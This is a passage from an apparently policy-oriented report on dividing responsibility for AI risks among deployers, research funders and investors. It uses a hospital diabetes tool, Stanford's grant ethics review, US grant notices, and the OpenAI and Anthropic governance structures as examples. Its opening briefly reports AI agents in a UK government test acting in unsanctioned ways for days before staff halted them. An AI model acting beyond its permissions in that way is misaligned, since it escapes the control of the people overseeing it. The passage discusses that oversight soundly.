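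The maintainer who rejected the malicious code had all three. The maintainer could read the proposed change and did not have to decide that day, and nobody could add the code without the maintainer's approval. AISI's staff had the authority but not the information. They stopped every run within an hour of the security alert on 28 July, but the agents' unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July. Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards may be too late, so it is better to require a person's approval before any step that is hard to reverse, such as sending a message or changing a prescription. If the agent takes hundreds of such steps a day, the person approving them will have the same problem as the nurse, and the deployer should remove some of the agent's permissions instead.

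A deployer can test its supervisors as well as its software. The hospital could mix 20 predictions it knows are wrong into a month's normal work, while keeping them from affecting treatment, and count how many the clinicians catch. If they catch only six, the hospital should not describe supervision as a strong safeguard. The hospital could also track how often clinicians overrule the tool, which takes less work. If no clinician has disagreed with the tool in six months, either it is remarkably accurate or the clinicians are not checking its predictions.

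### Risks of use and systemic risks

One proposal is that deployers should assess and reduce the risks of their own uses, but not systemic risks. The argument is that most harm comes from how a system interacts with staff, procedures and the people it affects. Testing the model alone reveals little about these interactions, whereas a hospital can see that its night staff ignore alerts or that one clinic records blood tests in different units. The hospital cannot realistically test a general-purpose model for weapons risks, and if required to, it would probably copy the developer's assessment under its own name.

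The proposal is sound, but it depends on understanding "use" broadly. The UK test was a use, and it put at risk people who had no connection with AISI. A hospital that considers only its own patients would overlook the outsiders whom an agent with internet access could affect. A national benefits agency that runs one model on millions of claims can also cause very large-scale harm through its own use, and it should not be able to call that harm systemic and leave it to the developer.

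A single deployer cannot detect some harms. If a diabetes tool misses kidney disease slightly more often in one ethnic group, each of 500 hospitals may see only a few cases and put them down to chance. Each hospital can have a duty to record its cases in a common format and report them to somebody who can combine them, usually the provider or a regulator, but it cannot reasonably have a duty to recognise the pattern alone.

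Deployers may also misjudge the risks of their own uses, because organisations tend to notice problems that fit their existing routines. A hospital's IT department will think of downtime and data breaches before it thinks of patients who cannot read the letters the tool generates. Including nurses and patients in the assessment requires few resources and identifies some risks that technical staff would miss.

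### What a small deployer can do

A small deployer makes the same decisions with far fewer people. It may also have too few cases to learn much from its own results, however skilled its staff. Suppose ten patients at a rural hospital develop kidney disease in a year, and the diabetes tool misses two of them. The observed miss rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%. If twenty similar hospitals combined their records and the tool had missed 40 of 200 patients, the interval would narrow to roughly 15% to 26%.

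Small deployers should buy or share testing where they can. A regional network could pay one evaluator for all its members, or a university hospital could run the test for its smaller neighbours. The buyer should ask whose records the evaluator used, which version of the tool it tested and who paid for the test. A certificate based on patients in a large city hospital, or on last year's version, is weak evidence for a rural hospital today. Combined results can hide how the tool performs at one unusual hospital, so each member should still check that its own data have the same format and units as the shared test data.

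A deployer can reduce the testing it needs by narrowing how it uses a tool. The rural hospital could restrict the diabetes tool to adults whose ages and conditions the evaluator covered, and prevent it from changing records or booking appointments. It could also begin with a silent trial, in which the tool makes predictions that clinicians don't see and somebody later compares them with the diagnoses. This trial takes months, but it puts no patient at risk from a wrong prediction. The hospital can take all these steps without access to the model or the developer's permission, although it may need the seller's help to configure the software.

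If nobody can test the tool and no narrower use is safe enough, the remaining choice is to decline it. Declining can also leave patients worse off, so the fair comparison is with the care they get now. A tool that misses 20% of cases may be worth having if clinicians working without it miss 35%, provided they don't relax their own checks once they have it. The case for declining is strongest when a mistake would be serious and hard to reverse and the hospital would be unlikely to notice it. If the tool comes as part of the records system, declining means switching it off and checking after each update that it is still off.

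## Duties that public and charitable research funders can meet

The public agency that paid for the early research behind the diabetes tool could not retrain the model or switch it off in a hospital. But it could attach conditions to the funding the researchers wanted. The EU AI Act exempts much AI research, so the grant agreement may be the only binding document that mentions a project's risks to outsiders.

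### What a funder can do at each point

| Point in the grant | What the funder can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before applications open | Choose topics and refuse others | Somebody else may pay for the work |
| Application | Require a statement of the risks and planned safeguards | Applicants may not know what to look for |
| Between selection and award | Hold back the money until a review is finished | Reviews need time and suitable reviewers |
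| During the project | Pay in stages, each after agreed evidence | The evidence usually comes from the grantee |
| Before publication | Require tests before the lab releases a model's weights | The term has to be in the agreement from the start |
| Alongside the project | Pay for outside testing or safety research | The funder cannot make others use the results |

Choosing topics is the strongest of these powers, because a funder does not have to monitor work it never paid for. It is also the least precise, because refusing to fund models that predict which chemicals are toxic may keep a tool from poisoners but also denies it to people trying to make safer medicines.

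Funders can be more precise by paying in stages. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, required a separate review before a controversial experiment could go ahead. It would have been the country's first field trial of a technology for cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, but the researchers eventually withdrew it. REF's *Governing science and technology responsibly*, a case study from Britain's national assessment of university research, credits the withdrawal to the framework for responsible innovation behind the review. But universities submit these case studies to show their own influence, and a patent dispute also contributed to the withdrawal.

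The amount a funder holds back has to be large enough to make compliance worthwhile for the lab. Suppose a lab has a $1 million grant to train a model, and the agreement requires an outside test costing $80,000 before the lab publishes the weights. If the funder has only $50,000 left to pay when the model is ready, the lab saves $30,000 by skipping the test and giving up the last payment. If the funder has held back $200,000, skipping the test costs the lab $120,000. The hope of future grants gives the lab another reason to comply. But a small lab may need the $200,000 for salaries, so it would often be better for the funder to pay for the test itself and hold back less.

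Funders can use publication terms to require openness or restrict it. Bloomfield's draft law article, *The Republic of Science Grants*, describes how the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has used them to require openness. In 1992, the NIH told grantees to publish full genetic sequences within six months of producing them. By 1997, it required them to release sizeable amounts of genetic data within 24 hours, but many grantees could not meet this deadline or found ways around it.

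A similar rule for AI could oblige a lab to publish model weights, which cannot be recalled once released. A funder could instead require the lab to publish the paper and test results immediately, and the weights only after the model has passed an agreed test. It could also have the lab deposit the weights in a repository where the funder decides who gets access. That would give the funder some direct control even after the grant ended.

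### What happens when applicants have to list risks

Funders can easily require a risk statement, but applicants may not write anything useful in it. *Responsible Innovation* (Owen and Goldberg, 2010) describes an early British trial in which the EPSRC asked grant applicants for a risk register for the first time. The grants were for nanoscience that could help capture and use carbon dioxide. Applicants had to list the possible effects of their research on health, the environment and society, and any ethical concerns.

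Applicants mostly identified effects on researchers' own health from making and handling nanoparticles. They named few environmental effects and no future effects on society. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, add that applicants who had listed only minor risks said in interviews that they lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth".

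Applicants also had little reason to be frank. According to EPSRC (2010), peer reviewers assessed the registers and the funding panel considered them as a secondary criterion. An applicant who described a serious risk therefore gave the panel a reason to reject the project.

Some teams did better by including people from other disciplines, who planned to look for wider effects as the research went on. Another research council had offered to pay for social scientists to join the projects, a fairly cheap way for a funder to supply missing expertise. Delegates at a workshop on the trial agreed that it would be better to assess risks for a whole programme than project by project. This makes sense when twenty small projects contribute to one technology and no team can see their combined effect. But a programme-level review could miss the one lab that plans to publish a dangerous model, so a funder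 may need to review individual projects as well.

### How Stanford made review a condition of funding

Universities already have research ethics committees, but in the United States these committees protect study participants. Under federal rules, they must not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. *International scope of biomedical research ethics review* (2024) found that, of 22 countries surveyed, only the United States prohibits its committees from considering a project's implications for society.

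Stanford University set up its Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to cover those effects. Michael Bernstein, one of its founders, explains in Stanford HAI's *A New Approach to Mitigating AI's Negative Impact* that the university had "one point of leverage", which was the moment when researchers applied for internal funding. The first funder to take part was Stanford's own Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the steps:

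1. Researchers submit a short statement with their proposal. It covers risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and says how the design of the project will reduce them.
2. The institute judges the proposals on merit as usual and sends the review panel only those it wants to fund.
3. At least two panel members read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. They write comments and score their concern from 1 to 5, and the researchers see only the comments.
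4. The panel meets to discuss the proposals that worry it most and decides which teams have to respond.
5. Those teams reply in writing or meet one of the panel's chairs, and commit to specific safeguards.
6. The panel makes a recommendation, and the institute takes the final decision and releases the money.

This order partly addresses the frankness problem in the British trial, because the institute already wants to fund the project by the time the panel reads a statement, and the panel recommends rejection only as a last resort. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes a similar order in the EU's Horizon 2020 research programme. Applicants filled in an ethics checklist, and further checks usually followed the scientific evaluation. At least two outside experts reviewed each proposal that went to full screening.

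In its first year, the Stanford panel reviewed 41 proposals. It sent back all six large proposals and ten of the 35 for seed grants, which are small awards for early-stage work. Three of the seed projects had to respond more than once. The panel eventually supported all 41 proposals.

Some of the resulting commitments were specific. The panel feared that one team's AI tutors would replace teachers and favour the students who were easiest to keep enrolled. The researchers agreed to design the system for use with a teacher in the room, and to test it with diverse groups of students.

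Another team was developing sensors to detect stress at work, which an employer could use to monitor staff. After a meeting with one of the chairs, the researchers promised to explain the privacy protections in every paper from the project. These explanations might influence other researchers, but they would not stop a company from building the same sensor without the protections.

### What the Stanford evaluation measured

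Researchers from 23 of the 35 seed projects answered a survey, and 58% of respondents said that the review had influenced their project's design. The figure was 67% among those whom the panel had asked for a response during the review. The survey was small, and Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the 58%. All respondents were willing to go through the review again, although 37% of those whose proposals had passed without such a request would do so only if required.

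Interviews with 16 researchers suggested a more modest effect. Four could name a concrete change, and six more expected the review to affect their projects later. One team was considering making privacy its main research question. Another researcher said the panel's advice might have helped, but it concerned data the project had already collected.

Bernstein and colleagues could not yet measure whether the review reduced later harm, because their interviews ended in February 2021, when some projects had barely begun. They also had no record of what the researchers thought about ethics beforehand, and a few participants had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. In the survey, 73% of respondents thought the review had made public criticism of their project less likely. But a project can escape criticism and still do harm, particularly if the people it harms never learn that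 an AI system was involved.

It was also too early to check whether teams had kept their commitments. Stanford planned to review these each year as part of the normal grant report. That follow-up matters more than another satisfaction survey, because the safeguards described in an application protect people only if the team carries them out.

The evaluation provides reasonable evidence that reviewers notice issues that applicants miss. On 26 of the 35 seed projects, the panel raised an issue that was not in the researchers' statement. Those issues varied in importance, and some were matters for the ordinary ethics committee, but the result is still much better than the British registers that listed no social effects.

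By November 2024, the review had covered more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million. Stanford HAI (2024) described the experience in advice to the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US research funder. The most common risk was bias, which came up in 80% of HAI's projects, followed by deliberate misuse in 61%.

The Stanford team also notes that extra review takes time and expertise, and that merit panels are already expensive to run. It therefore suggests that the NSF add one or two suitable reviewers to an existing panel, which may take less time than setting up a separate process like Stanford's. The team found that researchers without ethics training needed a well-designed template, with questions such as what could go wrong if the tool malfunctioned.

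In the first year, the institute also had to build extra time into its schedule and let the panel contact applicants before they knew officially whether they had won. Some applicants argued that a harm was unlikely when they should have said what they would do about it. Panel members, used to judging papers and proposals, tended to act more as gatekeepers than as coaches.

Sometimes neither the applicants nor the panel knew which safeguards would be adequate. One team proposed an algorithm to predict the toxicity of new chemicals, and the template helped them realise that somebody could use the algorithm to find poisons. The panel asked for stronger safeguards than the team had offered. The researchers consulted government officials, companies and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. They returned to the review team, which began developing its own guidance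 on the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

### The conditions missing from US grant notices

A funder that leaves a condition out of a grant can rarely add it later. In 2023, journalists reported that public housing officials in the United States had bought security cameras with federal crime-prevention grants and used them to monitor their tenants. Some used facial recognition, and some used recordings of lease violations to justify evictions. Members of Congress asked the Department of Housing and Urban Development, which had paid for the cameras, to intervene. The officials had broken no rules, so the department could only ban automated surveillance in future grants.

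Bateyko and Levy (2025), in *One Bad NOFO?*, investigated how often federal agencies set such conditions in advance. A notice of funding opportunity (NOFO) announces a grant and sets out its purpose, criteria and restrictions. They collected 40,514 notices published on the government's grants website between 2009 and 2024, excluding those from defence and intelligence agencies. A search for terms such as "machine learning" found 633 notices. They read these and kept the 407 that funded AI or encouraged grantees to use it.

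Only nine of the 407 set explicit guardrails on AI. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, refused to fund "black box concepts" such as machine learning in a programme on water pollution. The National Institute of Justice required teams building tools against human trafficking to hand over their prototypes for outside auditing. The Library of Congress barred grantees from using generative AI to produce teaching materials.

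Bateyko and Levy's figure of nine excludes general rules, such as those on data management, unless the agency applied them to AI. In 108 of the notices, agencies were paying for education or professional training in AI, and many of those programmes would not need restrictions on a model. The sample also lacks notices from the NSF and the NIH, two of the largest research funders, probably because they publish them elsewhere. The study therefore provides little evidence about basic research.

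The finding is more worrying for the 25 notices that Bateyko and Levy identified in sensitive areas such as policing, education and healthcare. Federal agencies buying AI for themselves in these areas could face extra checks, but the White House's rules on the government's use of AI have not covered grants under either President Biden or President Trump.

In 109 of the 407 notices, the agency suggested AI as a way to meet a programme's goals. The housing department, for instance, proposed machine learning to identify tenants at risk of eviction. When the idea is the agency's own, it should at least state which uses of the predictions are prohibited. One sentence banning facial recognition and the use of footage in evictions would have given the department grounds to act over the cameras.

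Some agencies have also paid for safety work. The State Department offered a 2024 grant for work to reduce the risks of AI-enabled chemical design, and the Department of Homeland Security asked applicants in 2019 to propose ways for its civil rights office to oversee machine-learning tools.

### How biology divides the checks

US policy on dangerous biological research, such as experiments that could make a virus more infectious, gives the funder fewer things to check alone. The version that the Biden administration published in May 2024 divides the duties among three parties.

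| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Lead researcher | Recognise that a proposed experiment may fall under the policy, tell the institution, and watch for changes as the work proceeds |
| Research institution | Have a committee confirm the researcher's judgement, weigh risks against benefits, and draft a plan to reduce the risks |
| Funding agency | Review the plan and approve it before the work goes ahead, and send research on the most dangerous pathogens for a further review by its parent department |

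The lead researcher knows the experiment best but also has the most to gain from it, so the institution checks that person's judgement. The institution gains from the grant, so the agency checks the plan, but it does not have to inspect every laboratory.

The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", a term the order defined very broadly. According to Bloomfield, the order also aimed to control research done without federal money. Violators could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. By July, the NIH had suspended dozens of studies.

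The order also gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, but the office missed the September 2025 deadline. That left researchers with a policy due to be replaced and a pause whose scope was unclear. A university planning research that either might cover should ask its funding agency, in writing, which rules apply.

An AI funder could copy the three layers, but it would have less to build on. The biological policy lists the pathogens and kinds of experiment it covers, but nobody has an equally settled list of dangerous AI projects. A university AI lab may also have no equivalent of the biosafety committees and trained staff at universities that work with pathogens. A funder could start with a short list of triggers, such as training a model on data about pathogens or publishing the weights of a highly capable model. It would also have to pay for someone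 at the university to check projects against the list.

Enforcement is also weak in the biological system. Bloomfield judges the NIH to be good at writing rules for how scientists work but weak at enforcing them and at recognising when scientists have too much autonomy. Bloomfield would give oversight to an agency more focused on enforcement when serious errors are hard to spot or mistakes could be disastrous. Some AI research fits that description, so a grant condition should not be the only protection against its most serious risks.

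### Influence during and after the grant

A funder seldom sees the daily work. If a researcher on the diabetes project replaces one set of patient records with another in March, the agency may not learn of it until a report in December, if at all. Bateyko and Levy note that US agencies visit grantees and read their reports, but focus more on fraud than on performance. The agencies rarely use their power to recover money from grantees who depart from the agreed goals.

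Gardner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical funding for trustworthy AI*, propose that funders require a "Trustworthy AI Statement" from applicants and then monitor whether the project follows it. Monitoring is the harder part. Funders could realistically ask for evidence at two or three points when the project can still change, such as after the team has chosen its data and again before it releases the model. Monthly reports would mostly be paperwork, because few agencies have the staff to read them.

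After the last payment, the agency has little leverage except over researchers who want another grant. If the researchers start a company to sell the diabetes tool, its investors can have voting rights for as long as they hold shares, but the agency has none.

One charity tried to get more than this. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy, a US philanthropic funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and took on oversight of safety and governance with another board member. Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to matter more than the money.

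In 2019, OpenAI created a profit-making arm, and Microsoft invested $1 billion, about 33 times the size of the grant. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. When the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within a week.

The grant gave Open Philanthropy a vote on OpenAI's board and inside information for about four years, slightly longer than the payments lasted. Outsiders cannot tell how far Karnofsky changed OpenAI's decisions, so he may have had more influence than the public record suggests. But he had only one vote among several, and Open Philanthropy could not veto later changes. The charity was also not a fully independent check, because two of OpenAI's researchers were, by its own disclosure, its technical advisers.

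A charity that wants lasting influence needs written terms that still apply after the grant ends, such as a duty for the recipient to publish safety tests or a veto for the charity over changes to certain policies. OpenAI might well have refused such terms for $30 million, especially if it expected to need far more money from others. A university lab that depends on one charity would be much more likely to accept them.

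### The costs of attaching conditions

Grant conditions take time away from research, and small teams have the least to spare. The best figures on this burden come from ethics review of medical and other studies involving people. Bloomfield cites a RAND survey of NIH grantees in which more than 70% had changed their most recent study after review, and 12% reported considerable or extensive costs and delays from the changes. Almost one in five had abandoned or decided not to pursue a project because of the prospect of review. Some of those projects may have deserved to be dropped, but others were probably harmless.

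Stanford's experience suggests that a light process is tolerable. Researchers there thought the statement should be about a page long, and the panel usually gave feedback within one to two weeks. A funder could ask every applicant for a one-page statement and reserve tests and staged payments for the few projects that train or release a capable model.

Reviewers' lack of expertise is harder to fix. In one of the notices that Bateyko and Levy examined, the State Department restricted funding for AI projects partly because it had nobody to evaluate them. Admitting this was probably better than approving projects it could not judge. Small charities could share a review panel or pay a university to run one. Prunkl and colleagues warn that weak statements can give a false sense of security. Approval from an unqualified panel would make this problem worse, because a later developer or hospital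 might mistake the approval for evidence that the system is safe.

Researchers may also take their project to a funder with fewer conditions. The NIH reduces this problem in biology by requiring institutions that receive its grants for genetic research to follow its safety rules even in some work it does not fund. AI funders could do the same with universities, or agree on common conditions among themselves. Neither approach would reach the companies training the most capable models, which do not need grants. A condition can still be worthwhile if some of the work moves elsewhere. A public agency that does not want its money spent on releasing an untested model can decline to fund the release, even if a company might pay for it.

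The objection from academic freedom has become stronger since 2025. The US government cancelled more than 400 NSF awards after an internal review of awards containing words related to diversity, equity and inclusion, according to reporting that Bloomfield cites. The Hastings Center's *Submit a Comment* opposes a White House budget office proposal that would require political appointees to approve grants. A vague condition about "harm to society" would give such appointees another reason to reject research they dislike.

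Funders can limit this danger by naming the risk and the required safeguard in the call for proposals, and by having independent experts judge compliance. Applicants should be able to see and answer any objections, as they can at Stanford. A rule that a lab must test whether a model can help with biological weapons before publishing its weights restricts far less than a power to stop any project with unwelcome social effects, because it covers one act and leaves researchers free to publish their arguments and most of their findings.

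## Duties that investors can meet

The venture capital fund that bought shares in the diabetes software firm has rights that the research agency never had, and it keeps them for as long as it holds the shares. It may be able to see the firm's accounts, appoint a director, block certain decisions and refuse to pay for the next stage. How far it can use these rights to make the tool safer depends on the terms of the investment agreement and how badly the firm needs more money.

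### What each kind of investor can do, and when

Contracts vary a good deal, but the usual pattern looks like this.

| Investor | Usual rights | When it has most leverage | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early venture fund | Regular information, often a board seat, vetoes over some decisions | Before it signs, and again when the firm needs another round of funding | Its share shrinks as others invest |
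| Large company that also supplies computing or technology | Whatever its commercial contracts give it, sometimes with few votes or none | When it negotiates or renews the supply | The developer may find another supplier |
| Lender | Accounts, promises written into the loan, early repayment if the borrower breaks them | Before it lends, and when the borrower breaks a promise or needs a new loan | It usually has no vote |
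| Public shareholder | Published information, votes, resolutions, sale of its shares | Before a shareholder vote, if others join in | It usually holds a tiny share |

An early fund's influence fades unless written terms protect it. Suppose the fund buys 20% of the software firm, and in each of three later rounds the firm issues new shares that make up 20% of the enlarged total. The fund's stake falls to about 10%. A veto isn't diluted, although later investors may insist that the fund give it up. Investors normally ask for vetoes over matters that affect their money, such as a sale of the firm. The fund could also ask for a veto over selling the tool for use on a new group of patients before the firm has tested it on them.

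A lender gets the same repayment whether the firm does fairly well or very well, so it gains little from a risky launch. It could also lose its money if a scandal ruined the firm. Lenders therefore have a reason to favor caution, but only about harms large enough to threaten repayment. A loan agreement could require the firm to report serious incidents within a few days, and this clause would take the lender almost no effort to add.

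Even an investor with strong rights may not want to use them. Suppose an outside test would delay the diabetes tool by three months, at $250,000 a month, and remove a fault with an expected loss of $2 million. The firm expects to pay only a quarter of that loss, because hospitals and patients would bear the rest:

Cost of the delay to the firm = 3 × $250,000 = $750,000

Saving to the firm = 25% × $2,000,000 = $500,000

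The test is worth $1.25 million to everyone combined, but it leaves the firm $250,000 worse off and a fund with a 20% stake $50,000 worse off. A bigger stake would not change the fund's decision, because the fund takes the same share of the firm's costs and savings. The fund would favour the test only if the firm expected to pay more than 37.5% of the loss. A fund that cares only about its return on this firm will therefore tend to make the same decision as the firm. A pension fund that also owns shares in hospitals and insurers bears more of the $2 million loss, so it has a stronger financial reason to insist on the test.

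### The OECD's ten examples

The OECD expects investors to carry out due diligence on the AI companies they finance and gives ten examples of how. They run roughly from mildest to most severe. The right-hand column applies each one to the diabetes tool.

| The OECD's example | What an investor in the software firm might do |
|---|---|
| Include harms in portfolio risk assessments or investment analyses | Record missed kidney disease as a risk before deciding to invest |
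| Talk to stakeholders to help identify risks | Ask clinicians and patients how a wrong prediction would affect them |
| Raise concerns with the company and request information or action | Ask for error rates by age group and a date for fixing the worst |
| Ask the company for a clear reason for adopting AI | Ask why the tool needs a general-purpose model when a simpler one might do |
| Coordinate with other investors | Agree with the other shareholders on one set of questions |
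| Start or join efforts to improve market standards | Help to write a common testing standard for clinical tools |
| Sign public pledges with like-minded investors | Promise to back only clinical tools that somebody outside the firm has tested |
| File shareholder resolutions where necessary | Propose that the firm publish its test results |
| If other methods fail, consider voting against directors or selling the stake | Oppose the director who blocked the tests |
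| Announce publicly that it has sold or excluded a company for failing to do due diligence | Explain why it left |

The OECD notes that early-stage investors often have leverage because they help to shape a project. But its ten examples suit shareholders in a large listed company better than venture funds. None covers the terms of the investment, such as a board seat, a veto or money paid in stages, although the guidance elsewhere recommends writing expectations into commercial contracts. A fund that followed the list in order could do no more than a risk assessment and a conversation just before signing, when it has the most leverage. It would do better to make the third example a condition of the deal.

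There is some evidence on whether the collective steps work. From 2022, a coalition of investors approached 44 of the 150 technology companies in a public benchmark, focusing on those that had published no AI principles. The OECD reports that this helped push 14 more companies to announce principles by 2023, bringing the total to 47. Many companies were publishing AI principles in those years anyway, so the coalition may not account for the whole increase. Publishing principles also does not mean that a company has tested its products.

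The OECD considers leaving an investment a last resort, for cases where attempts to reduce the harm have failed or are not feasible, or where the harm is very severe. Staying will often be better if the company is improving or could realistically improve. An investor should also consider how much leverage it has and what harm its departure might do. If an investor cannot leave, the OECD recommends that it record the problem internally, keep monitoring the company and revisit the decision when circumstances change. The investor may also want to explain publicly why it stayed.

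This advice makes sense for public shareholders in particular. When a pension fund sells its shares, another investor buys them, and the company loses no money. The new owner may also ask fewer questions. Refusing to join a new funding round is a much stronger step because it withholds money the company hoped to spend. Venture funds often can't sell easily, so this is usually the realistic way for them to leave.

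### How ready venture funds are

Few venture funds seem able to assess AI risks well. Reframe Venture, a network that promotes responsible investing, surveyed 56 venture investors between September 2025 and February 2026 with Project Liberty Institute and ImpactVC. The survey's research lead described the results in ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*. Only 14% rated their own firm's assessment of AI risks as good, and 27% thought their firm had enough in-house expertise, although 74% were confident about environmental, social and governance issues in general. UK Private Capital's *Field Notes from SuperReturn Venture* (2026) adds that fewer than half included responsible AI in their due diligence.

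The sample is small and far from random. Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* (2025) says the organisers distributed the survey through Reframe Venture's and ImpactVC's own communities. Reframe Venture's *Almost-Year-End-Wrap-Up* (2025), an open call for answers, set a target of 100 responses. The 14% represents about eight people. Even if the sample were random, the true figure could be anywhere from about 7% to 26%.

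Members of a responsible investing network probably know more about the subject than most of their peers, so the industry as a whole may be worse prepared than the survey suggests. But the organisers have an interest in finding a shortage of skills, because they have a due diligence tool to promote and Reframe Venture also offers training. The investors also rated themselves, and nobody checked their assessments against what later happened to the companies. The result justifies asking a fund who will judge its AI risks, but it is not a reliable estimate for all venture capital.

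*Pioneering VC Survey* (Fehlinger, 2026) reports that 73% of the investors surveyed expected companies with stronger responsible AI practices to be more likely to succeed financially. If they are right, a fund gains by demanding the outside test, contrary to the calculation above. But the respondents came from the organisers' networks, and the survey did not measure returns. Their expectation is more plausible for a hospital tool, whose buyers will ask for evidence, than for a free chatbot.

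Pressure can also come from the pension funds, charities and other institutions that supply a venture fund's money. About half of the respondents expected responsible AI to come up the next time they raised a fund. *Investors Backing Venture Capital Are Concerned by the Social Impact of AI* (Fehlinger, 2025) describes an earlier study of such institutions in America and Europe, in which 75% saw harm from data and AI as a significant long-term investment risk. These institutions have the most leverage before they commit money to a new fund, since they normally cannot direct its individual investments. A pension fund could ask who on the venture fund's staff can read a test report, and require an outside adviser if nobody can.

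### When $13 billion did not buy a board seat

The experience of Microsoft, OpenAI's best-known backer, shows that the investor who supplies the most money is not necessarily in charge. The best account of Microsoft's rights is in *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and further investments in 2021 and 2023 brought the total to $13 billion. The early agreements let Microsoft appoint a director to the board of OpenAI's controlling non-profit, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements dropped the right. Microsoft's remaining voting rights mostly concerned ordinary investor protections. When the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, it gave Microsoft no notice.

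The CMA opened an investigation because Microsoft might have played an important part in Altman's return four days later. Any influence Microsoft had came from its ability to offer jobs to the staff who were threatening to leave and from OpenAI's dependence on its computing power, not from a vote. An investor's influence does not necessarily make a company safer. Here it helped to undo a decision of the non-profit board that was supposed to put OpenAI's mission first.

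UK merger law distinguishes three levels of power over a company. An investor with material influence can affect the company's policy, one with de facto control can in practice decide that policy, and one with legal control has a controlling interest, which generally means more than half of the voting rights. The first level is close to leverage, and the other two are close to control. In March 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 and by then had a high level of it, but did not control OpenAI's commercial policy.

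The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined Microsoft's investment, its supply of computing, and its rights to use and sell OpenAI's technology as sources of power over OpenAI. Computing seems to have mattered a great deal, because the CMA gave particular weight to recent changes that had made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing until January 2025, when the companies announced that it would have only a right of first refusal on most new capacity. An investor can therefore lose leverage even while its investment grows, if the company comes to rely on it less for computing.

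The decision is limited as evidence about safety because the CMA was asking whether it had the power to review the partnership as a merger, and did not examine whether Microsoft could have delayed a dangerous model. It also describes the partnership as it stood in early 2025, before OpenAI reorganised. But the arrangement was not unusual. A January 2025 staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission covered this partnership and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. It described rights to be consulted, some rights of control, and requirements that the developer spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services.

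A company in Microsoft's position can therefore carry heavier duties than its shareholding alone would justify, but those duties should match its power. It can ask for test results before selling the developer's model to its own customers, refuse to sell a model that fails, and write conditions into its computing contracts. Microsoft could not have promised that OpenAI's board would consult it, because it had no right to be consulted.

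### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to sell shares to the public, separates financial stakes from voting rights much more explicitly. The company plans to have five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Right to a share of the profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One per share, up to 49.9% of the total | Yes |
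| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven founders, which holds one share | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest, which also holds one share | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

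*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) identifies Amazon and Google among the holders of Anthropic's Class N shares, which let them own billions of dollars' worth of the company without a vote on who runs it. These shares gain votes only when their holders sell them to an unaffiliated buyer. An investor who bought a tenth of all Class A shares would have about 5% of the votes and could not win a vote that the founders opposed.

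The one exception is when most of the founders cannot agree. The Class F share's votes then follow the split among Class A holders, so a safety resolution with 60% support in Class A would pass. Otherwise, according to the filing, public shareholders will generally be unable to affect any outcome.

Later funding rounds currently give investors little leverage. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, so it will depend on its customers, its suppliers or new investors later. Amazon and Google supply it with both computing and money, and their contracts probably give them more influence than their shares do.

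Anthropic says it aims to balance investors' returns against its public purpose, and shareholders who want faster growth will find it hard to force the company to take more risks. Shareholders who want more caution are equally weak under this arrangement and have to rely on the trust. Mowshowitz doubts that this is enough, because the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and its members look better suited to corporate governance than to AI safety. A pension fund that buys Class A shares can still ask questions and publish its votes, but those dividing responsibility should not count it as a check on model releases.

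### What Google supplied to Character.AI

An investor that also supplies technology may have to defend itself in court over a product it did not sell. The main case so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), an early ruling by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida on claims against a chatbot company, its founders and Google. The court had to treat the plaintiff's allegations as true, so the account below contains claims that nobody proved at trial.

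Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked at Google on a conversational model called LaMDA. Google refused to release it to the public in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November and founded Character Technologies, whose app, Character.AI, let people talk to chatbots that imitated fictional characters and others.

In May 2023, the company began using Google's cloud service, including specialised chips for running its model. In return, Google received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024, Google agreed to pay $2.7 billion for a licence to the technology, rehired both founders and gave up the note.

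Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, started using the app in April 2023 and became dependent on it. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. She alleged that the chatbots' design, which made them seem like real people, had caused his death, and that Google shared responsibility.

Google replied that it had not made or distributed the app, and that being an investor and service provider was not the same as aiding a wrong. In May 2025, the court allowed the claims against Google to proceed on several grounds.

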